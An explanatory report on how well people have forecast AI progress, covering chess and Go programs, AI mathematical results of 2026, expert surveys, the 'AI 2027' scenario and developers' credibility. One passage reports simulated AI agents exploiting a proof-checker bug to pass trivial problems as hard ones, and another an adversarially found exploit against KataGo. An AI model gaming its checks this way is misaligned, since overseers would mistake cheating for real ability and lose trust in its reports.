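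In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses but people do not. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched those numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only the patterns that they could teach to another neural network and that did not already appear in human games. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that illustrated it well.

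Four top grandmasters first tried, unaided, to find the best moves in chess positions based on concepts from AlphaZero. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack but can understand.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and practice with unusual positions may account for some of the gain. A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to a network. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it provides little evidence about the rest. Although chess has only 64 squares and six kinds of piece, people needed six years after AlphaZero appeared to extract these few lessons from it.

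### Go and the move nobody expected

The advance in Go was less expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one in March 2016.

In the second game, AlphaGo placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in that position. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance that a person would play the move was about one in 10,000. The move turned out to be highly effective, and Genewein and colleagues quote Lee as saying afterwards, "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

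Professionals could soon explain what the move achieved, and their own play changed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo, and they tried new moves more often. The surprise in Go was therefore what Arbital calls Vingean, because people could not name the move beforehand but could learn from it once they had seen it.

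In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, unexpectedly won 14 of 15 Go games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. He used a strategy that another program had discovered by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of stones, a danger that KataGo failed to notice but a competent human player would have seen. A forecast that the superior system will win, which seemed the safest kind in the chess argument, can fail when an opponent finds a situation unlike those in the system's training.

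### Mathematics in 2026

The change in mathematics was much more abrupt. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI could handle problems at about contest level, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). Four months later an OpenAI model disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This took them 88 hours, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). Todd (2026) reviewed the forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that hardly anyone had predicted such fast progress.

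Forecasts of which problems would be solved were no better. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company produced its October release by giving one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. Trying thousands of problems to solve hundreds makes sense if nobody can tell in advance which ones the model will solve. Very few people would have predicted one of the results, a way to multiply very large integers slightly faster than the supposed limit.

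### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerned formulas that take several numbers and produce equally many new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A formula's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes volume near a point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that any two different inputs then give different outputs, however far apart they are.

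In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. The formula takes three numbers, x, y and z. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of the three output numbers, for example, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second input comes to 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A patient student could check the rest in an afternoon. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated their computer-checked version to the day of the announcement.

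The formula was hard to find, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The determinant of a formula this complicated can have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. Three general polynomials of the same degree together have only 360 adjustable coefficients, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

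By the day after the announcement, mathematicians had a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear expression, with the other two multiplied together to form the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. A small change cannot turn one of these choices into another, so inputs close together never give the same output.

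The construction starts with more than three dimensions, and it gives a counterexample only if a suitable three-dimensional slice of it can stand in for ordinary space. Tao could verify that one slice works, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. Even so, people understood most of the discovery within about a day, after failing to make it themselves for decades.

### Old tools in an unexpected place

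The conjecture disproved in May was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. OpenAI's model found a better one. According to the mathematician Will Sawin, its advantage over the grid is roughly 1 percent more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, or about 2.7 times as many after a hundred doublings.

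Nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, had listed the problem among his ten favourite Erdős problems a month earlier, as an example of how far mathematicians still had to go. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Bloom thought that to find the solution, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, translate his construction into algebraic number theory, and know a specialised part of that subject well. Many people met some of these conditions, but apparently nobody met all four.

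Bloom's explanation helps us understand the discovery, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it. A forecaster could have listed all the tools, since each had been standard in number theory for decades. But there are far too many ways to combine known tools with open problems for anyone to examine, and almost all of them lead nowhere.

### A theorem that nobody announced

Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.37, as the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) recounts. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the result contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2. In October and November 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the limit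 is exactly 9/4. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, this means about 5.6 million steps instead of the 1 million that an exponent of 2 would have given.

Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the limit's value surprised Aaronson less than that anyone could prove a limit above 2. The proof connects matrix multiplication to the seemingly unrelated problem of checking a list for repeated items. If a faster way to multiply matrices existed, circuits that check many separate lists could share so much work that they would be smaller than the minimum possible size.

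The last step needs a minimum size for those circuits. The model had proved that, for a list of n items, the number of logic gates must grow at least as fast as n(log n)ᵃ for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems on general circuits had grown only in proportion to n. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT called the subject "essentially a black hole" for research since the early 1970s. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University thought that this step might matter more than the result about multiplication.

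OpenAI had not announced the theorem. Williams and Zamir noticed it while reading the paper, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* adds that Zamir could not tell whether anyone at the company had seen its importance before publication. He found the text long and hard to follow. The theorem was public for up to ten days before the press reported its significance. Experts in the field could recognise it, but only once they had read the right page.

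### Papers whose authors cannot explain them

Computers can now check mathematical proofs much faster than people can understand them. A computer could confirm Alpöge and Claude's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis before people understood it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the formal version still ran to about 300,000 lines of code after shortening, or 76,000 in its most compressed form, and that leading mathematicians were only starting to follow the argument. OpenAI has begun to treat explanation as separate work. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that, for some later results, the company formed groups of outside experts to examine its models' work and write their own accounts. One group includes the scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which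 OpenAI's model refuted.

The clearest institutional evidence comes from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The committee for its 2027 meeting writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why people study them. Its members worried that speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own work. They limited each author to five submissions and required a video for every paper.

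STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas in person, and they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The previous two meetings had drawn about 800 submissions each, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable guess for 2027. The public list has 1,665 submissions.

The committee's statement is good evidence that people can now obtain results without understanding them, but weak evidence that the results are beyond human understanding, since an author who never tried to follow a proof has not shown that nobody could. A proof that experts had studied for years and still could not follow would be stronger evidence, but the proofs of 2026 are too recent for that. At present, the main limit on people is time. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) notes that many of the papers in the October release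 run to more than 100 pages, that only 127 of the 722 came with code for checking the logic, and that OpenAI published the model's reasoning for just ten.

The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians reward solved problems only as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this proxy. A similar caution applies to forecasts that treat a solved problem as a sign of wider progress. People who solved a hard problem usually had to develop ideas that helped with other problems, but a machine's solution may come without any ideas that people can use.

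### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible limit on what such systems can discover, which they call the abstraction barrier. Co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis is that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond the concepts people have already formed, and that it surpasses people only through speed and memory. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic concepts, because an agent that has experiences must first connect physical reality to symbols.

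To illustrate the barrier, the report describes a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. Without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, such a model seems very unlikely to derive general relativity. This is probably true, but the test is harsh, because no person alive in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than 250 years, many intermediate theories and much observation.

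Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer version in 2025. He asked whether an AI with the information Albert Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said that AI systems at the time clearly could not. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a model might fail only because it had read too little. Much less text survives from before 1915 than developers use to train today's models. Developers would also have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training text.

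The mathematical results of 2026 cannot replace this test, because the models had read modern mathematics and people had stated the problems for them. The results do show that much can still be done with existing concepts. In the clearest case, the unit distance proof, the model applied known ideas from several fields and introduced no new technique, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by SoylentNews (2026). If the barrier exists, it did not prevent AI from solving a problem that people had failed to solve for 80 years.

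The November results are harder to classify. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), and infers that AI is now making general mathematical tools. A method that settles several old problems at once largely fits what mathematicians mean by a new idea, but this one builds on tensors and their geometry, which are human concepts.

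The report uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring or recombining existing ideas and creating a new way of thinking. It places Move 37 and AI's proofs mostly in the first category and relativity in the second. The line is less clear than this suggests, because Einstein's theory relied on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in the 1850s. Einstein added a reason to apply that geometry to gravity.

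AlphaZero is a better test of Lerchner's stronger claim, that computation alone cannot find new concepts. It learned without human games, and the study with grandmasters suggests that it formed concepts that people lacked. A defender can reply that people had already turned chess into symbols by supplying the board and rules, so AlphaZero never had to decide what counts as a piece. A defender who makes this reply can keep the claim for the physical world but must give it up for any field that people have already written down in exact rules, including all of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning through interaction may get past the barrier, and that large groups of AI agents might reach superintelligence even if no single agent crossed it.

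The barrier also affects how much people can foresee. If AI can only rearrange human concepts, people should be able to follow its discoveries given enough time, and Vinge's comparison with a dog's mind does not apply. If AI can form its own concepts, forecasters may be missing whole categories, as a butterfly has no concept of insecticide. The evidence from AlphaZero suggests a possible middle case, in which AI forms new concepts that people can learn from examples once someone has extracted them.

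### Where the comparison breaks down

Chess, Go and mathematics have exact rules and answers that a machine can check. This makes systems easier to train and lets people accept a result before they understand it. A proposed economic policy has neither advantage. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would easily recognise a superintelligence, because a convincing test would require comparing it with a large organisation of experts over several years.

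Physics falls between mathematics and policy, since its theories are exact but only experiments can decide between them. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying to construct a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. One failure proves little, particularly in a year when so many other attempts succeeded. But even a mathematically perfect theory would have needed an experiment to show that it describes the universe.

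Automatic checking can also go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If people rely only on the checker, they may mistake such cheating for superhuman ability.

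The transitions in chess and Go were also confined to those games. Players could spend years studying AlphaZero because their opponents, their tournaments and the rest of their lives stayed much the same. Mathematicians already have less time, since OpenAI published its November results seven weeks after a release that will take years to understand. A general superintelligence would create the same shortage of time in many fields at once, including the AI research that people would rely on to understand it.

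## How past forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Hardly anyone forecast the mathematical results of 2026, but one surprise is not enough to judge forecasters by. People have been giving dates and probabilities for advances in AI for decades, and many of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### Twenty-five years away

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists, and 17 percent of them expected machines with adult human intelligence in 20 years, or around 1992. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists this poll alongside one taken in 2006 at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. In the 2006 poll, about 41 percent thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought they never would.

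Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in 2012 and found that experts had done no better than anyone else. Müller and Bostrom, who cite the pair's later work, add that the predicted date tends to be about 25 years away no matter when the prediction is made, so it gives no information about when such AI will arrive.

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, looked like another example. They invited 549 people and 170 replied. The median reply gave even odds that by 2040, then about 27 years away, a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In the next large survey, in 2016, the corresponding date was 21 years later, though that survey asked about a more demanding kind of machine. The forecast date has come closer since then.

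### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks them when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table takes the numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

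| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

These dates depend heavily on the wording. The 2024 survey also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a worker, it can presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why they aren't. The gap was wider a year earlier, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. If a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, the 2042 figure is not precise to within a few years.

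One of the survey's forecasts has already failed badly. According to Todd, the median researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to first solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later, in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey.

The 2054 date was also hard to reconcile with the survey's other answers. Respondents expected machines to be better than people at everything, including mathematics, 12 years before that date. Superhuman mathematicians might still need time to solve a particular problem, but 12 years would be a long time for them to take.

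The sample may explain part of the error. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10 percent of the recipients replied. AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies were under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. If so, people who had seen the newest models were less likely to be invited.

### The tournament of 2022

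The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded accuracy and had participants argue with one another, whereas the surveys asked people for their opinions once. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, a mix of subject specialists and superforecasters. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

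| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. If the results had been independent, the probability of the combination would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures.

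Neither group was cautious about technology in general. Both expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and both expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or one that assumes nothing will change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The result therefore supports extending a trend for a few years, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

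### Forecasts that expired within weeks

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Its forecasts are recent, but several were outdated almost immediately.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. According to a comment below the article, the set contained only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. The exact score is therefore unreliable, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

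The same thing happened with time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest task that any AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, but OpenAI's systems may already have reached one, according to Naam's conversion from benchmark scores.

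On the Millennium problems, LEAP did better than the survey of researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. For 2030, the median was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters. LEAP's condition was easier to meet than the survey's, because substantial help was enough.

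Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 40 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious forecast or publicity. Hassabis's estimate was off by about two months, though OpenAI solved one first.

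Mayland gave only 2 percent for 2027 because LEAP counts a problem as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier success, the wait was seven years. The official answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no, and everyone who gave a low probability will score well, including people who thought AI was far from solving such a problem.

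### The forecasters who were nearly right

A less select group did better in a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran at the start of 2025. The site recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

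| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Todd answered a question about FrontierMath for LEAP in August 2025. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Although the panel had seven more months of evidence than AI Digest's readers, most of its members expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than those readers had expected by the end of 2025. The actual score passed 90 percent in September 2026.

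Enthusiasts are not clearly better forecasters, since they also overestimated progress on software repairs and public worry about technology. Their revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Even from the correct figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many of them assumed would have led to revenue of at most $19 billion.

### Todd's scorecard

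Todd's October 2026 article finds that, over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

He also scored his own forecasts. Of five formal ones, three were on course to fall within his stated range and two were much too low. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. One of his explanations is that he had pictured progress on the wrong scale. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10 percent is to 20, but he had been thinking of it as a rise to 12. He had also assumed a rate between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster trend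 continued.

Which forecasters look most accurate depends on the questions. Todd's are mostly about revenue and the areas where AI has improved fastest, benchmarks and mathematics. Forecasters who expected slower change were right about the wider economy. Todd, like most others, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

A different choice of questions reverses the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small anonymous website, tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had resolved five. The prediction of the Olympiad gold medal was correct, and the other four gave dates that were too early. They include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen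 for their prominence prove very little, but Todd's rule for company leaders is also generous. It allows a forecast to be wrong by a factor of three, so something promised in five years could take fifteen.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred, and one of the most detailed. It described month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

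Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. Software repair was among the slowest areas. The scenario had SWE-bench scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use, were on schedule.

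The grade is less firm than it looks, because the forecasters assigned it themselves and it depends on how progress is measured. On METR's 80 percent time horizon, progress was 104 percent of the predicted pace when compared with the curve that the forecasters' model implied, but 66 percent when compared with the curve they had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February result from about 65 to 75 percent.

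Small differences in the grade change the projected date considerably. The scenario came out in April 2025 and put the takeoff between 21 and 33 months later. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75 percent, the range would be 28 to 44 months, and the takeoff would end earlier, in December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

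"AI 2027" overestimated the pace of AI progress, but by much less than most other forecasts underestimated it. The median researcher's forecast for the Millennium problem was off by a factor of about 15.

### The right mechanism with one wrong number

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report known as Biological Anchors. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a system as capable as a person, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. It then estimated how fast effective compute would grow, and so when enough would be available. The median date was in the early 2050s.

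Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the odd-looking parts of this method held up well. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200 percent, meaning that efficiency roughly tripled each year.

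This error compounds. Over five years, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7-fold at Cotra's 30 percent a year, but 243-fold if it triples every year. If human-level AI requires a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, and physical computing power for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, reaching that level would take about 18 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and about 12 at the true rate.

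Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that of the four main parts of her model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source covered six image-recognition systems, and she adjusted its estimate towards slower progress. Later work showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on tasks that researchers have already mastered.

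It is too early to call the rest of Cotra's report correct. Nobody has built the system whose cost she estimated, so the judgement that her anchors were about right is based on how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go. The claim that her date was wrong is reasonable, and she had moved it herself to 2040 by 2022, but that claim is also based on comparing her forecast with newer ones.

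### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has revised its dates several times. At the end of 2025 it moved them back, and its model then predicted superintelligence in 2034 (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*). In spring 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

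Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median date had been about 2030. The group gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

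Forecasters can reasonably change their minds after new evidence, but if they use evidence well, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. The project's dates have moved both ways. The dates in AI Impacts' four surveys have moved earlier each time, which may mean that researchers adjust too slowly. Three changes are weak evidence of this, since random changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

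But the size of a revision shows how uncertain the earlier date was. One report was Lifland's largest single reason for moving an event from three or four years away to about one. A forecaster should expect a shift that large from one report only if the range of plausible dates was already several years wide. The new dates are unlikely to be much more precise, because they rest on the same report. The project's 1.7 is 2^0.8, which combines METR's central estimate of a doubling with its guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4, and a figure at the low end would have given the forecasters little reason to change their dates.

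Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a date from the evidence, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their data, including staff estimates of productivity that METR considered very weak, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who calls for far more concrete evidence.

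Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He says the basic reason these dates are so unstable is that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when something happens. Any such date should come with a range of at least a few years, and the surveys need a range of decades.

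### Whether accuracy carries over

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views about the distant future deserve the most trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with that person's estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

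Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate.

The tournament was a weak test of whether participants' accuracy was related to their other opinions, and a real link could have gone unnoticed. Participants differed little in accuracy, which made any correlation hard to detect. Only some of the resolved questions concerned AI, and the four benchmark results largely measured the same thing.

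More questions of the same kind would not remove a deeper difficulty, which is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expected AGI to take decades, largely because he considered benchmarks a poorer guide to it than Lifland did. Even if both had predicted every score in the table above, the results would not have shown which of them was right.

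A useful test of rival views of a takeoff would need a near-term event on which they disagree. The speed-up METR reported is perhaps the first such event. Someone who thought a feedback loop was impossible should have given the speed-up almost no chance, so it counts somewhat in favour of those who expected such a loop, although so large an effect this soon was very unlikely even under their most aggressive models.

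### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents how soon after reaching the human level machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. People who had attended conferences on AGI put the chance within 30 years at 90 percent, while the most-cited AI researchers put it at 50 percent.

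*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked a similar question. The median answers were a 20 percent chance of a dramatic rise in the pace of technology within two years and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. Twenty-nine percent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or very likely to be broadly correct, and 50 percent thought this was unlikely or very unlikely.

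These forecasts can be tested only once human-level AI exists by the survey's definition, and the 30-year ones only much later. They estimate how soon superintelligence would follow and do not cover what it could do. Nobody has scored a forecast of a superintelligence's abilities, because no superintelligence exists. The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9 percent.

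## What developers can credibly say about their systems' behaviour

Outside forecasters have a mixed record on AI, but the companies that build it have seen training data, test results and unreleased models that nobody else has. How much weight their claims deserve depends on the subject. Their evidence is strongest on how they trained a system, weaker on how it behaved in tests, weaker still on how it will behave in use, and weakest on how a much more capable successor will behave.

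### When expert judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had studied experts' mistakes, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements are often good. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had a long time to learn them from quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions when they notice an infection early. People who pick individual shares mostly do not meet them, even when they feel confident.

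Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals can be expert at one part of their job and not at another, and may not notice where the skill ends. AI developers can predict a large model's loss from small models, and they find out within months whether they were right. This doesn't mean they can predict what the model will do when someone asks it to break into a computer.

When other people have to rely on an expert's judgement, it also matters whether the expert has a scored record of earlier judgements, access to the facts, and incentives that do not reward a wrong answer.

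A 2025 METR trial shows how badly people can judge their own work without feedback. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Specialists in machine learning had predicted a larger saving than the programmers did.

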